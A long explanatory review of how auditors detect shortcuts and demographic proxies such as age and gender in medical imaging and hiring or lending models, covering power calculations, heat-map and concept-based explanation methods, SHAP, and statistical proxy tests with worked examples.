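### The right effect may not be zero

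A hospital tag should not affect a diagnosis, so a test for it has a known right answer. Adebayo and colleagues use this to define a "spurious score". They take images that a model does not assign to a particular class, add the tag, and measure how often the model switches to that class. They treat a model as relying on the tag if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1.

There is often no such reference for age. Suppose that in the earlier example, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age. Among the older patients, 48 ill people and 8 healthy people have the shadow, so someone with it has an 86% chance of being ill (48/56). Among the younger patients, 32 ill people and 12 healthy people have it, so the chance is 73% (32/44). A model that predicts these two probabilities for the same shadow fits the data accurately.

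An auditor can't tell from this 13-point difference alone whether the model is faulty. If 60% of both groups were really ill, and doctors had missed some illness in the younger patients, the correct difference would be zero. The auditor also needs to know about the disease and how doctors diagnosed it. Age sometimes has a legitimate role in medicine. Duffy and colleagues mention that heart ultrasound has established reference values for different ages, because healthy hearts change with age.

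Even clearly unequal results may not come from a shortcut. Brown and colleagues examined a model for skin conditions, trained on data in which patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients. When the researchers varied how strongly the model encoded age, they found no significant effect on fairness, so the misses probably had a cause other than an age shortcut.

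In hiring, the right answer is often as clear as it is for a tag. If two applications differ only in whether the first name is a man's or a woman's, the model should score them equally. But it isn't obvious how some artefacts should affect a model's output. Patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department are X-rayed in bed, so signs of a portable machine are evidence of how ill a patient is. They don't show which disease the patient has, however, and a model that relies on them may miss the disease in patients who can walk.

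### The effect may be too small to notice

Suppose that a hiring model offers interviews to 50% of men and 47% of equally qualified women. An auditor compares separate samples of men and women, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none (5% significance). The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

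where p₁ and p₂ are the two interview rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.47, this is 7.84 × 0.4991/0.0009, or about 4,350 people per group. An auditor with 500 men and 500 women would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the difference.

The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by its square.

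| Interview rate for men | Interview rate for women | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 47% | 4,350 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 17,400 |

A difference of 3 points would not trigger the four-fifths rule either, since 47/50 is 94%. But if 100,000 women applied, 3,000 fewer of them would get interviews. In medicine, the sample may need to be even larger, because the auditor can count only patients who have a disease when comparing how often a model misses it in two age groups. If one patient in ten is ill, finding 4,350 ill patients per group takes 43,500 patients per group.

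A strong artefact is far easier to detect than a demographic proxy. If adding a tag flips 85% of a model's decisions, an auditor who tries it on ten images will see at least five flips 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time if the tag flips only 10% of decisions. Part of the advantage comes from comparing each image with an altered copy of itself. Paired tests like this also need smaller samples to detect a proxy.

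Differences between groups can be large. Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a model on X-rays from Spain and compared how often it missed each of 48 findings in patients over 80 and in those aged 18–40. For 45 of the findings, the rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. An ordinary comparison would reveal a difference that large with about a hundred cases per group, although the difference does not prove that the model used age as a proxy. An artefact that changes a model's scores only slightly can be as hard to detect as a weak proxy.

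### The auditor must suspect the attribute and have data on it

All these comparisons require the auditor to choose an attribute and know its value for each person. Medical datasets often lack this information. All six chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used in 2024 recorded age and sex, but only two recorded race. In those two, Gichoya and colleagues list race as unknown for 15% and 28% of patients. They left out Native American patients, because there were too few, and Hispanic patients, because hospitals recorded this group differently. They recommend that medical datasets include self-reported race where possible, and that developers audit their models by race, sex and age.

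An auditor who has the data may still compare the wrong groups. In the earlier hiring example, the model might reject women and men at the same overall rate but reject older women more often and younger women less often. A comparison by gender alone would not reveal this.

The last reason is weaker for age and gender than for many other attributes, because both are widely known as possible grounds for discrimination and hospitals routinely record them. Artefacts can be harder to check for because nobody has a complete list of them. An auditor can decide in advance to compare results by age, but is unlikely to test for a blurred background without already suspecting that it matters.

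## Explanation methods and the people who read them

An auditor who does not know what to suspect may turn to an explanation method, which takes a finished model and returns an account of what its output depended on. If a heat map highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray, or a first name came top in a ranking of inputs, the auditor would find a problem that nobody had thought to test for. In experiments, however, these methods have worked best on visible signals that the auditor already suspected. (Language models can also state their reasons in words, but such statements are part of the output, not a measurement of what produced it.)

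### What the methods take in and return

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and one possible answer, such as "effusion", and returns a number for each part of the input. For an image, the numbers form a heat map. The simplest version, the input gradient, measures how much the score for "effusion" would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad reduces the noise in this map by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts with a blank image, usually all black, gradually turns it into the real one, and combines the gradients along the way. Guided Backprop traces the score back through the network and discards negative signals at each ReLU.

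Concept activation testing, or TCAV, measures whether a model is sensitive to a concept that the auditor chooses. The auditor supplies some images that contain the concept, for instance a hospital tag, and some that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the model's internal representation, and its weights form a vector v that points towards "tag". If h is the representation of an X-ray and f(h) is the model's score for a class, the sensitivity is

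∇f(h) · v

A positive number means that moving the representation towards "tag" would raise the score. TCAV returns the share of the class's images for which the number is positive. A meaningless concept can get a high share by chance, so Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

Training-point ranking takes one test example and returns the training examples in order of their influence on the model's error for it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long, so influence functions estimate the effect as

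−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here L is the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If nearly all the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, the model may have learned to use the tag. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated it on a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

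### A test with planted signals

To test whether these methods reveal defects, Adebayo and colleagues built models with known defects. The models sorted X-rays of children's hands by stage of development, X-rays of knees by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used the spurious score to confirm that adding this signal changed more than 85% of a defective model's decisions and less than 10% of a normal model's.

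Because the researchers had planted the signal, they knew that a correct heat map for a defective model would highlight the signal and nothing else. They compared heat maps with a measure of visual similarity called SSIM, on which they regarded 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the defective model's heat map for an image with the signal, against the correct heat map. A high score is good.
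- **Unknown signal:** the defective and normal models' heat maps for an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because the defective model looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the two models' heat maps for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model looks defective.

The table gives the scores for the hand X-rays. "Gradient methods" means the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which had similar results.

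| Comparison | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

An auditor who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion from the heat maps, but the heat maps for the blur hardly resembled the correct ones. The size of this drop in similarity is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred images.

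Even for the tag, false alarms were a problem, as the heat maps often highlighted it when the model did not use it. When the researchers compared the normal models' heat maps with the one that would be correct for a defective model, the scores were 0.41 to 0.63 for the two X-ray tasks and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs. Guided Backprop had the best score for a known tag but also the most false alarms. Earlier research had found that methods of this type hardly respond to changes in a network's later layers, which may explain why Guided Backprop's maps looked similar whether or not the model was defective.

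The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert an auditor who had only untagged images. But scores of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the gradient methods' heat maps did differ between the two models. An auditor would normally have no sound copy of the model for comparison and would have to recognise from the one model's heat maps alone that something was wrong.

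TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts they tested, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It did not detect the blur even when they included it. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the defective and normal models. They also tried ACE, which finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

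Training-point ranking worked when the test image contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. A common check on such rankings counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. This check was falsely reassuring because the count rose for defective models. All the training images with a tag came from one class, so a model that matched images by tag would also appear to match them by class.

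### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that identified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Each person saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal, but did not warn the others (the "blinded" group). The table gives the median ratings.

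| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Defective model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanation methods led blinded participants to conclusively reject the defective model. With an explanation, they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which was lower than their rating without one. Participants who used training-point ranking also gave the normal model a 3, so their lower rating doesn't show that they could tell the two models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have raised some doubts, since blinded participants who used them rated the defective model one point lower than the normal one. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the defective model.

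None of these experiments involved age or gender as a proxy. The blur is the closest comparison, because it has no outline and is hard to see in a heat map. But the researchers applied it to one class and confirmed that it controlled most decisions, while a demographic signal usually correlates with several outcomes and shifts a model's scores only slightly. They also knew where the blur was, but nobody knows what the correct heat map would be for a model that relies on signs of age throughout an X-ray.

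Demographic signals are easier to test for than tags, because every chest X-ray contains some signs of the patient's age and sex, while an auditor who opens untagged images can't see a tag's effect directly. With TCAV, an auditor who has patient records could also use X-rays of women and men as the two sets of images. The auditor would have to choose gender as the concept, and the result for blur suggests that TCAV may still miss a gender signal.

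### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a defect even if people cannot recognise it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a defective or a normal model. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it was not trained on, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

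For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), the researchers trained 100 defective and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. With heat maps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of images and 99–100% on the other. With influential training examples, it was right 80–89% and 68–87% of the time, and with concepts, 71–74% and 57–72%. It could often detect a defective model even from images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes the artefact had never affected, although the researchers saw nothing unusual in the heat maps for those images.

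This weakens the claim that the explanations themselves lack the information, and casts doubt on visual similarity as a measure. In a test with artificial heat maps, Cardozo and colleagues found that pure noise scored 0.965 when compared with the known signal, while a perfect map scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two random images, so similarity scores seem to depend heavily on the images compared.

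However, the reply does not show an auditor how to find an unknown proxy. The researchers trained the classifier on 70 models that they had deliberately made defective with the same artefact. To build such a classifier for gender, an auditor would first have to suspect a gender shortcut, then train dozens of models with and without one. The experiments also used toy images and strong artefacts, so the accuracy might be much lower for a subtle proxy in real X-rays.

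### Comparing heat maps across a dataset

A more recent method applies a similar idea to demographic signals. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare heat maps from three models instead of asking a person to read them. The first is the model under test, and the second predicts the protected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third is a reference model that does the same task as the first but was trained on data in which the attribute and the label were roughly unrelated.

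The method, called OSCAR, divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average value in a model's heat map. It takes the median rank of each region over all test images to produce one ranking per model. OSCAR then calculates the partial correlation between the test model's ranking and the sex model's ranking, which removes what the reference model's ranking can explain. A high value suggests that the test model relies more than the task requires on the regions that reveal sex.

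The researchers tried this on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of celebrities, using extremely imbalanced training data. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, only 50 showed a woman without effusion or a man with it. The partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays, 0.89 for the brain scans and 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs. When they added more such exceptions to the training data, the correlation for chest X-rays fell towards zero, and the model's accuracy on its worst group improved. The measure therefore seems to track real reliance on sex, but such skewed data is a poor guide to whether it would detect a weak proxy.

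OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. In the celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the map highlighted the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of those regions raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%. For the same type of network on chest X-rays, the contributing regions were spread across the image, and accuracy on the worst group rose only from 26% to 30%. With another type of network, the X-ray result became slightly worse. The method could therefore detect a dependence on sex in X-rays without usefully locating it.

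To use OSCAR, an auditor must name the attribute, know its value for each patient and have enough data to train the reference model. The images must also be aligned so that the same region shows the same part of the body in every image. Anyone with such data could compare the model's error rates by sex directly.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heat maps for many images into clusters, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to a different way of reaching a decision. The auditor does not have to name an attribute. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on datasets whose misleading features included gender. They report that it struggles when features are complex or when examples that break the correlation are very rare. Both conditions are common with demographic proxies.

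Another recent approach combines heat maps with training-point ranking. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, which revealed shortcuts that ordinary attribution had missed. Their examples included small, localised patches, so the result may not carry over to signs of age that cover a whole X-ray.

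### How SHAP divides credit

Hiring and lending models usually take a table of inputs, not an image, and a common way to explain them is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It divides the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Imagine revealing a person's inputs one at a time and updating the expected prediction after each. An input's contribution is the change when you reveal it. Since that can depend on the order, SHAP averages the change over all possible orders. For input i, this gives

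φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already revealed, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a hiring model predicts a score of 60 − 4a − 4b, where a and b are two inputs that always have the same value. Both are 1 for half the applicants, who are mostly women, and 0 for the other half. The average prediction is 56, and an applicant with two 1s gets 52, so SHAP divides a difference of −4 between the inputs. If you reveal a before b, you also learn b, and the expected prediction drops from 56 to 52. In that order, a receives −4 and b receives 0. In the other order, b receives −4 and a receives 0. SHAP averages the two orders, so each input receives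 −2.

Some versions of SHAP ignore the correlation and fill in an unknown input with values drawn at random from the other applicants. Revealing a then lowers the expected prediction from 56 to 54, and revealing b lowers it to 52, so each again receives −2. If the model is instead 60 − 8a, the versions give different results. Filling in at random gives a the whole −4, while taking account of the correlation still gives −2 to each, even though the model doesn't use b.

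The same division can hide a proxy. Suppose one hiring model has a single clue to gender, which lowers an applicant's score by 8 points. Another model has 20 identical copies of the clue, and each lowers the score by 0.4 points. Both models also use ten job-related inputs, which are unrelated to the clue and add between 1 and 3 points each. Every input is true of half the applicants. The table ranks the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values.

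| Input | Clue in one column | Clue in 20 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Gender clue | 4.0 (1st) | 0.2 each (11th to 30th) |
| Strongest job-related input | 1.5 (2nd) | 1.5 (1st) |
| Weakest job-related input | 0.5 (11th) | 0.5 (10th) |

Each applicant gets the same score from both models. An auditor who looked at the ten highest-ranked inputs would find the proxy in the model with one column and miss it in the other. Real clues can be just as hard to find, even though they are not exact copies. Each of the 100 weak clues to gender in the earlier example would contribute only about 0.25 points to a prediction, although together they lower women's predictions by an average of 5 points. Adding up the SHAP values of related inputs would solve the problem only if the auditor already knew which inputs to add.

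The comparison also illustrates the Rashomon problem, in which many different models can fit the same data equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that, as a result, even a faithful explanation of a model can be arbitrary. Post hoc explanations can succeed, according to the paper, but standard training does nothing to guarantee it.

SHAP may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tested SHAP and LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. On artificial data, both tended to justify the output rather than show how the inputs had led to it, particularly when the data contained a misleading correlation. The paper's remedy reduced this tendency by only 1.8% on average.

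A feature's high rank in an explanation does not prove that it is a proxy. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. The models did well on common fairness measures, but marital status had a higher SHAP value than any financial input. They treat this as evidence of hidden gender bias, because marital status carries information about gender. But the SHAP value measures the whole effect of marital status on the model's prediction, and some of that effect may be unrelated to gender.

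Navya and colleagues also used SHAP on models that predicted gender from the other inputs. In one model, the credit limit had a SHAP value of 0.199, and five monthly bills had values of 0.202, 0.179, 0.036, 0.196 and 0.138. No single bill had a value much higher than the credit limit's, but the five add up to 0.751. The bills' combined effect may be smaller than this sum because contributions in opposite directions can cancel, but a ranking of single columns would not show the combined effect.

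### When people see the proxy but do not recognise it

People may not realise what a proxy means even when an explanation shows it clearly. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people recruited online in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants judged whether applicants would repay a loan on time, with help from a model biased against women.

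The loans came from Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender, assigning it so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. Some participants used a model that received gender directly. For the others, the researchers replaced gender with a single strong proxy, the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Women's colleges had correlations of at least 0.27 with gender, compared with about 0.08 or less for any other input that participants saw.

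Each participant judged ten applicants. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, so women's approval rate was 67% of men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

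The table gives the main effects. The fairness rating measures how strongly participants agreed, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair to different genders, so a decrease means they noticed the bias. Parity is women's approval rate divided by men's in the participants' own decisions, so an increase means more equal decisions. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Biased input | Change | Fairness rating | Parity |
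|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Adding explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| University | Adding explanations | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Gender | Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| University | Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, to people without explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| University | Disclosing the bias and the link to gender, to people with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* |
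| University | Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none of them | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the chart included gender, but not when it included the university. In both cases, the explanations made decisions less equal. The approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 points with the university model, while the rate for men did not change significantly. Even participants who recognised the bias followed the model more closely when they saw explanations.

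Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some people relied on their own opinions of a college when they had no explanations, while some who saw explanations adopted the model's view, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Explanations also made decisions slightly more accurate, by 4 points for gender and 2 for university. But the researchers had built the difference between women and men into the outcomes, so agreeing with the biased model often counted as being right.

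Disclosure helped most with the university model. After participants with explanations learned about the bias and which colleges were associated with women, they approved 10 percentage points more women, and parity rose by 0.16. Parity rose by 0.10 when they were told about the bias but given only a general warning about proxies. Because everyone received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, practice could account for part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to account for all of it, since parity did not change significantly among people without explanations.

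The last row of the table shows that participants given explanations and both disclosures were better at noticing the bias than participants given no explanations or disclosures, but their decisions were not significantly more equal. Disclosure mostly offset the harm that the explanations had caused.

Experienced loan officers might respond differently from people recruited online. But the task was easier than a real audit, because the proxy was one visible input and the researchers could tell participants which colleges to watch for. If the same information had been spread over dozens of inputs, participants would have had no single bar to question, and the researchers would first have had to work out which inputs revealed gender.

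## Testing whether the inputs reveal age or gender

An auditor who knows each person's age or gender can test how well a model's inputs predict it. Several of these tests need only the data, so a developer can run them before training a model. For age, the auditor usually has to choose a cut-off first, such as 25, which separates the two groups in the German credit data.

### Correlation, mutual information and classifiers

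The simplest test is the correlation between one input and the attribute. In the earlier hiring example, the correlation between having a career gap and being a woman is 0.35. Correlation only measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. If women were common among applicants with about ten years' experience and rare among those with much more or much less, the correlation between experience and being a woman could be zero.

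Mutual information measures a relationship of any shape. It is the amount by which knowing an input X reduces uncertainty about the attribute Z:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Half the applicants are women, so H(Z) is 0.693. Among applicants with a gap, 80% are women and the entropy is 0.500. Among the others, 40% are women and it is 0.673. The average, weighted by each group's share of applicants, is 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.75 × 0.673 = 0.630. The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.630 = 0.063, or 9% of the original uncertainty.

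An auditor can also calculate mutual information for a combination of inputs, but this becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty yes/no inputs have more than a million possible combinations, and most datasets have too few people to estimate the share of women in each.

A more powerful test is to train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the inputs and measure its AUC on new people. Ceccon and colleagues used this test to measure the strength of proxies.

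The table compares the three tests. The first three rows use invented examples from earlier sections. The last row uses the Adult census data, in which women make up 94% of the 242 people who work in private household service, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026).

| Information about gender | Correlation | Uncertainty removed | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 0.35 | 9% | 0.65 |
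| 100 weak clues | 0.10 each | 0.7% each | 0.92 together |
| Two inputs that match for women and differ for men | 0 each | 0% each | 1.00 together |
| Work in private household service | 0.09 | 0.6% | 0.50 |

The classifier finds the weak clues and the matching pair, which tests of single inputs miss, but it finds the pair only if it can use combinations of inputs. Logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each input, so its AUC on the pair would be 0.50. A low AUC from a less flexible classifier is therefore weaker evidence that the inputs don't reveal age or gender. All three tests miss the household workers because they average over everybody, and few people have that job.

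A high AUC also doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues removed inputs from the Adult data one at a time, starting with those most correlated with gender. The AUC fell from 0.93 with 13 inputs to 0.78 after six removals, then to 0.57 after the seventh. A developer who deleted only the six most correlated inputs would have left a strong proxy in the data.

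### Finding the most revealing values

In Sharma's distributional proxy test, the auditor divides a feature into regions, which can be single categories, such as occupations, or ranges of a number, such as ten equal-sized bands of income. The auditor then calculates a group's share of the people in each region. The highest share is the test statistic, and the feature counts as a proxy if that share is at least a threshold T.

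Someone with a 30-year credit history is almost certainly at least in their late forties, but a five-year history reveals much less about age. Sharma mentions length of credit history as a possible proxy for age and suggests that a lender could cap it instead of deleting it.

The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on a number B that the auditor chooses:

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

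B is a Bayes factor, the number of times as common the region must be among group members as among everyone else. The formula follows from Bayes' rule: the odds of membership within the region equal B times the odds in the population. With B = 19, if a group is half the population, its odds are 1 to 1 in the population and 19 to 1 within the region, so T is 0.95. If the group is 3% of the population, T is 0.57/1.54, or about 0.37.

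A fixed threshold of 0.95 would treat groups unequally. The test would flag a region for the 3% group only if the region were about 614 times as common among members as among others. For a group that is 80% of the population, 4.75 times would be enough.

Sharma compared the test with other measures on 10,000 simulated records, 20% of them for people in the group. The proxies had three shapes: group membership that rises steadily with the feature, a concentration of members in the middle of the feature's range, and a value that 1% of people have. The table gives average results when the most revealing region is 40 times as common among members as among others.

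| Shape of the proxy | Highest group share | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With B = 19, the threshold is 0.83, so the test detects all three. Mutual information is more than 20 times as high for the steady rise as for the rare value, so no single cut-off for mutual information would suit both. But when the region was exactly 19 times as common among members, the test's average statistic was only 0.74 to 0.81, so the test would often miss a proxy that only just qualifies.

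The values in the AUC column are somewhat lower than a classifier could achieve. For the first two shapes, Sharma ranked people by the feature's raw value, which cannot single out people with values in the middle of the range. A decision tree could, and its AUC would be about 0.72. For the rare value, even the best classifier would reach about 0.52.

In the Adult data, where a third of the people are women, the test with B = 19 flagged three values as revealing gender. Two were the obvious "husband" and "wife", and the third was work in private household service. The highest of many shares can be high by chance, so Sharma compares the lower end of a confidence interval with the threshold. For household workers, the lower end was 91.3%, just above the threshold of 90.4%.

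The test did not flag being married, although men make up 89% of the 22,379 married people in this dataset. Men are already two thirds of the dataset, so being married raises the odds that someone is male only about fourfold. Marriage has a mutual information with gender of 0.101, compared with 0.004 for household service, a job that 242 people hold. A model that relied on marriage could affect far more people than one that relied on household service. Sharma's test is therefore more useful alongside the average measures than in place of them.

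Mutual information can also be misleading about which values identify a group. For people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, the birthplace with the highest mutual information was the United States, but only 1% of people born there were in the group. The Philippines and China ranked lower, although about 95% and 98% of people born there were in the group.

Sharma also tested census data from California, with B lowered to 3. The test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race alone", because this group was 12% of the population but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The paper also describes a way to adjust a flagged feature using the other inputs. In this example, three settings of the adjustment kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that the income model gained from education, while making the group less concentrated at any one education level.

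Sharma works for Upstart, a US online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on methods in the paper. These ties matter partly because the user chooses B, and a lender could set it high enough for its own inputs to pass. The career gap, for example, is four times as common among women as among men, so it counts as a proxy if B is 3 but not if B is 19. Sharma suggests calibrating B against features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores.

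The test also examines one feature at a time. Each of the 100 weak clues in the table is only 1.2 times as common in one gender as in the other, so none would come close to the threshold. Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends that lenders also compare outcomes between groups.

### What the inputs alone cannot show

The tests so far show that a model could use age or gender, not that it does. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) call the first proxy capacity and the second proxy use, following Tschantz. In their example, a network could probably predict skin colour from a set of face photographs, but that does not mean every face recognition system trained on them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

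Suppose two hiring models receive the same inputs, including whether an applicant has a career gap. One subtracts 4 points for a gap and the other ignores gaps. Any test of the inputs gives the same result for both models. Huang and Hooker likewise treat a classifier's success at predicting the attribute as evidence only of the potential for proxy discrimination.

A negative result can be more conclusive than a positive one. A model's predictions cannot reveal more about gender than its inputs do, so if the inputs contain no information about gender, the model has no proxy to use. In practice, though, an auditor can try only a few classifiers on a limited number of people, and the AUC can be near 0.5 even if a rare input value reveals gender.

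### Searching for combinations that affect the output

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, test for capacity and use together. They count a combination of inputs as a proxy only if it is associated with the attribute and also influences the output. A linear model's prediction Ŷ is a sum of terms, β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. Yeom and colleagues define a component as any part of this sum:

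P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

An α of 1 includes the whole term, and an α of 0 leaves it out. Values in between matter because half of one term plus the whole of another can be a stronger proxy than either term alone or both together. The two conditions are

association = Cov(P, Z)²/(Var(P)·Var(Z)) ≥ ε

influence = Var(P)/Var(Ŷ) ≥ δ

where the auditor chooses ε and δ. Association is the squared correlation with the attribute, and influence compares how much the component varies with how much the prediction varies. The researchers advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

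Suppose a model gives equal weight to the 100 weak clues, and job-related inputs unrelated to gender account for half the variance in its predictions.

| Component | Association with gender | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| One clue | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 clues | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole model | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With both thresholds at 0.05, no single clue would count as a proxy, but the 100 clues together would.

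There are too many components to check them all, so the method finds the most influential one whose association is at least ε. The exact version can be hard to solve. A simplified version takes less than a second but overestimates influence, by a factor of about three or four in one of the researchers' datasets. The simplified version can therefore prove that a model has no proxy above the thresholds, but it sometimes flags a model that has none.

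The researchers trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. They measured race as the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The single input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

They also studied the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the list's model, so they trained a linear model on its eight inputs to imitate the scores. Components whose association with race was at least 0.05 all had an influence of 0.03 or less, and the proxies for gender were even weaker.

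An auditor can exempt one input that the model has a good reason to use. The search then ignores any proxy that would no longer be a proxy without that input, unless the proxy is much more strongly associated with the attribute than the input is. When Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, the remaining proxies for race were considerably weaker. In the crime model, exempting any one input made little difference because other inputs carried nearly the same information.

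A component can have a large influence inside a model but little effect on its final output. One component of the crime model varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did, because other terms cancelled most of it. In an extreme case, a model might add 4 points for an input that hints at gender and subtract 4 for an identical copy of that input. The input would not affect anyone's score, but either term alone could count as a proxy. An auditor would have to check the combined effect before concluding that the model treats women differently.

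The method also works only for linear models. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, propose using logic instead of correlation to find combinations. For one person's decision, they find a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the same result whatever the person's other details are. They then check whether everyone who fits those facts has the same gender.

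In one example, a model rates a man as a good credit risk. The facts behind the decision include that he is single and wants a car loan, but not his gender. No woman in the German credit data is both single and seeking a car loan, so the explanation can apply only to men. Being single reveals his gender by itself, because all the single applicants in the data are men, but the same check would also find facts that reveal gender only in combination.

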